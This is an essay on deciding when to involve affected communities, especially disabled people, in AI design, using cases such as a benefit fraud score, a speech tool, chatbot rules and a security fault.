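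A buyer can leave some decisions open after signing a contract. Accessibility Standards Canada requires buyers to include a clause that lets them end the contract if the system no longer meets accessibility or equity criteria. With such a clause, customers who stutter could help judge whether a bank's voice menu meets those criteria, even if the bank chose the menu without them.

The community may already have answered a team's question. Partnership on AI tells companies to read existing research first, preferably by members of the community, and to deal with known harms before asking people to describe them again. The Canadian standard would make this easier, because it requires organisations to keep a public register of harms, contested decisions and barriers that people have reported.

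Before relying on a community's earlier answers, a team has to check that they apply to the new question. Interviews with blind people about screen readers may contain nothing useful about software that describes photographs. If the community refused the system, the team should stop, or at the very least go back to the people who refused rather than look for others who are more likely to agree.

### Is it a matter of values, experience or fact?

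Many design decisions involve several kinds of question, which call for different people. Suppose a welfare agency has to choose the score at which software flags a claimant for possible fraud. At a low threshold, the software flags 800 people who have committed fraud and 200 who are innocent. At a high threshold, it flags 450 who have committed fraud and 50 who are innocent.

Statisticians can work out these figures, and a public vote would not make them more accurate. But the figures don't show what happens to an innocent person whose payments stop for six weeks. To learn that, the agency needs to ask claimants who have been through it.

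Many people should be involved in deciding whether catching 350 more cases of fraud justifies accusing 150 more innocent people, because this is a question of values and concerns taxpayers as well as claimants. Since the agency is using public power, elected representatives should make the final decision.

Participants can explain what is at stake in a conflict like this, but a workshop may not resolve it. *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, a 2021 review by the British innovation foundation Nesta, found little evidence from real projects that participation had helped people with competing interests reach a compromise.

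Calling something a question of fact can also become an excuse for delay. Accessibility Standards Canada does not allow organisations to put off protecting disabled people from serious or irreversible harm just because they can't yet quantify the risk. A hospital that plans to replace its sign language interpreters with software should speak to deaf patients without waiting for error rates.

### Who bears the harm, and who understands it?

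Harm concentrated on a few people calls for targeted participation, while a small harm that everyone shares calls for a broad sample or ordinary user testing. Suppose one version of a bank's voice menu delays each of 100,000 customers by ten seconds a year, or about 278 hours in total. Another version delays 28 customers by ten hours each, or 280 hours in total. A survey would be a reasonable way to find out about the ten-second delays. To find out about the ten-hour delays, the bank has to reach the 28 customers, because nobody else will have noticed them.

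Harms from different products can add up for the same person. In one week, a bank's software may misunderstand a disabled person, a captioning tool may garble their words at work, and an identity check may reject their face. Each company might consider its own mistake minor. The Canadian standard requires organisations to consider such cumulative harms, but a team that studies only its own product will struggle to find them. A disability organisation may find them more easily, since its members tell it about many products.

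The people a system harms may not have all the knowledge needed to fix it, as with the hospital algorithm that gave Black patients fewer resources. The team then needs both experts and members of the affected group, who should be able to question the experts' conclusions. If the missing knowledge is about how one person speaks, moves or lives, the team needs that person. If nobody has the knowledge yet, a small trial may produce it, as long as people can still get the service without AI.

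Partnership on AI recommends working with several groups, because different problems arise at different stages. It also recommends including people who are critical of the company. Critics may not trust the team, but they are more likely than its admirers to mention a serious fault.

### Can participants stop the project, and can the team look after them?

If a system could deprive people of their income or freedom, participants need some way to stop it, or someone independent must be able to stop it for them. Nobody needs a veto over minor matters, such as how quickly a music player responds.

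An agreed limit can sometimes replace a veto. For example, a bank and a disability organisation could agree that the bank will switch off its voice menu if it misdirects more than 5 per cent of callers who stutter. They would then not have to argue about the menu each time it failed. The bank could still break its promise, so the limit should be in a contract.

If nobody outside the team can stop a dangerous system, a legislature or regulator needs to deal with it before the team holds a workshop, which is no substitute for legal control. If the product works by harming the people the team would involve, there should be no project. Partnership on AI calls it "antithetical" to include people in designing such products, since their insights could make the harm more effective. It also wants companies to have a process for withdrawing from a project when participants identify a clear harm.

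A team may not be able to afford a project even if it is harmless. Besides pay, Partnership on AI tells companies to budget for travel, internet access, translation or captioning, childcare, and sometimes counselling or legal support. A team that can't afford all this should shrink the project before it cuts the support. For example, suppose a team plans four three-hour sessions with 12 people. Paying each person £20 an hour would cost £2,880, and captions at £60 an hour would add £720. If the team had only £2,000, it could hold the same sessions with five people and keep the captions for £1,920.

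If a court could order a team to hand over its notes about undocumented migrants, more money won't remove that risk, and the team may have to rely on published research or on an organisation that migrants already trust. The team should also plan how the project will end before it starts, as Nesta recommends. Participants need to know who will keep their recordings and whether the tool will keep working afterwards.

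### Four cases

The answers below assume a typical version of each case.

| Question | Speech tool for one person | Benefit fraud score | Chatbot rules | Security fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the decision open? | Yes | Yes, until the agency commits to it | Yes, and again at each update | No |
| Has the community already answered? | Only in general terms | Partly, through complaints and campaigns | Partly, through earlier surveys | No need to ask |
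| Values, experience or fact? | Mostly experience | All of them | Mostly values | Fact |
| Who bears the harm? | The user | Claimants | Everyone a little, some groups a lot | People whose data could leak |
| Who has the missing knowledge? | The user | Claimants, caseworkers and statisticians | Different people for different rules | Engineers |
| Can participants stop it? | Yes, if they have an alternative | Only if the law lets them | No | No reason to |
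| Can the team pay, protect and report back? | Usually | Yes, if payments don't affect benefits | Yes, though reporting to thousands is harder | It only has to inform people |
| What follows? | Individual involvement | An elected body decides, with targeted participation | Broad and targeted participation, plus experts | Experts fix it |

#### A speech tool for a person with a motor disorder

Someone with dysarthria should decide what their speech tool is for, which words it must get right and when it should give no output. Engineers can decide how to train it. Adapting a shared recogniser may be enough, so whether the person needs a separate system depends partly on cost.

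The user may not really be free to switch the tool off. If an employer provides it in place of a human assistant, an employee who dislikes it may have no other way to take part in meetings. Accessibility Standards Canada requires organisations that are considering assistive AI to assess it together with the person it is meant to help. In its main example, AI sign language interpretation should be used only if the deaf people involved agree, and they should be able to ask for a human interpreter at any time. The employer could promise the same for a speech tool.

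The decision is harder when the user communicates mainly through a carer. The carer may want the tool to recognise "I'm hungry" and "I'm in pain", while the user would rather tell jokes. The carer is a useful source of information, but the team should ask the user first, even if each answer takes several minutes.

If a company later wants to sell the tool to 10,000 people, involving one person will no longer be enough. The first user may like a small button that someone with a tremor cannot press, so the company would need to test its default settings with a varied group.

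#### A benefit fraud score

The agency should first decide whether to have a score at all, and the Situate AI Guidebook is meant for that stage. The legal minimum is a poor guide to whom to involve. If the score counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the agency will have to list claimants as an affected group, but it could do so without speaking to any of them.

A better process would involve claimants and caseworkers before the agency asks for bids, and would pay for independent statisticians to check suppliers' claims. Elected representatives would then decide whether to buy the system and how many false accusations to accept. The agency should also start from objections people have already made. For example, families in Allegheny County objected to software that treated poverty as a sign of danger, so another agency can anticipate that people may resent this without holding a new workshop.

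If the agency has already signed a contract it can't leave, a workshop on the score's design would mainly make the score look legitimate. Claimants could still help design the appeals process, while courts and legislators deal with the score itself.

Reasonable people will disagree about giving claimants a veto. The score can deprive claimants of an income, which is a strong reason to let them refuse it. But fraud costs taxpayers money that could have gone to other claimants, and those people would have no vote. A veto is even harder to defend for a child-welfare score, because the parents who held it might include some who put their children in danger, and the children could not take part in the decision.

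#### Behaviour rules for a general chatbot

The company should sort the rules before it decides whom to ask:

- How formally the chatbot writes can be a setting, so users don't have to agree on it.
- How it discusses a disputed election affects the whole public and calls for a broad sample.
- How it describes a photograph to a blind person calls for work with blind people.
- Whether an answer would help somebody make a nerve agent is a question for chemists and security specialists.

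A broad sample can inform these rules, but because of the boundary problem it can't give the company a democratic mandate. The company should also look at small groups' answers separately before it adopts a rule. It can save people some effort by first checking existing collections of public ratings.

People disagree about how much power the public should have over these rules. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) treat AI as infrastructure that society should manage collectively, like a public utility, so they think consulting communities is not enough. By that standard, a survey is far too weak. But people who see a chatbot as an ordinary product, which customers can leave for a competitor, may think a survey is more than the company owes its customers. Mushkani and colleagues still accept that the need for technical oversight or legal accountability can limit participation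 in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

#### A known security fault

Suppose a fault lets outsiders download the voice recordings of people who stutter, and 200 recordings leak each day. Delaying the repair for a three-week consultation would expose another 4,200. The engineers know how to fix the fault and nobody objects, so they should fix it at once, and the company should tell the people affected.

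Participation is more useful before an emergency such as a data breach than during one. Accessibility Standards Canada requires organisations to plan how they will protect disabled people after a breach. Disabled people could help write that plan, for example by pointing out that a warning by telephone is useless to many deaf customers.

The company may also need participants after the repair. A new login that gives callers ten seconds to read out a code could stop the leak but lock out people who stutter. The case is also this simple only while everybody agrees on the repair. If the engineers proposed deleting all the recordings, that could harm people who rely on them for a personal speech recogniser, so the company would have to ask those people.

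### Where the criteria conflict

Involving people at every stage, as the Canadian standard requires, can exhaust them. Partnership on AI warns of this "participation fatigue". An organisation with 40 AI systems that invited ten disabled people to each of six stages would have 2,400 places to fill. It could instead employ disabled people and appoint them to boards and committees, as Accessibility Standards Canada also recommends, so that participation is part of a paid job. But employees may find it harder to criticise the organisation, and they may live very differently from the people its systems harm. The organisation will probably need outside participants too, at least for the highest-stakes decisions.

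A team may be least able to protect the people it most needs to hear from. Partnership on AI tells companies to make a particular effort to recruit people whom the authorities criminalise or target, since developers know least about how technology affects them. Someone who could be deported may face more risk from attending a workshop than from the system itself. Some teams would let the person decide, out of respect for their judgement. Others would refuse to recruit them, because participants can't assess the risk without knowing who might obtain the team's records. Working through a trusted organisation reduces the danger but puts another intermediary between the participants and the engineers.

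A team that already knows the answer has no practical reason to ask again. Anyone who values participation as a sign of equal standing may still object, because people can want a hearing even when they have nothing new to report. The team can compromise with little effort by publishing what it believes the community has said, explaining what it will do about it, and inviting corrections. This gives people a chance to be heard without having to repeat their stories.

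The hardest choice comes when people could improve a system but not stop it. Some will take part to reduce its errors, and others will stay away to avoid making it look legitimate. A team can't make this choice for them, but it can tell them truthfully how likely the project is to go ahead without them, let them leave at any point, and promise not to say they approved the system.
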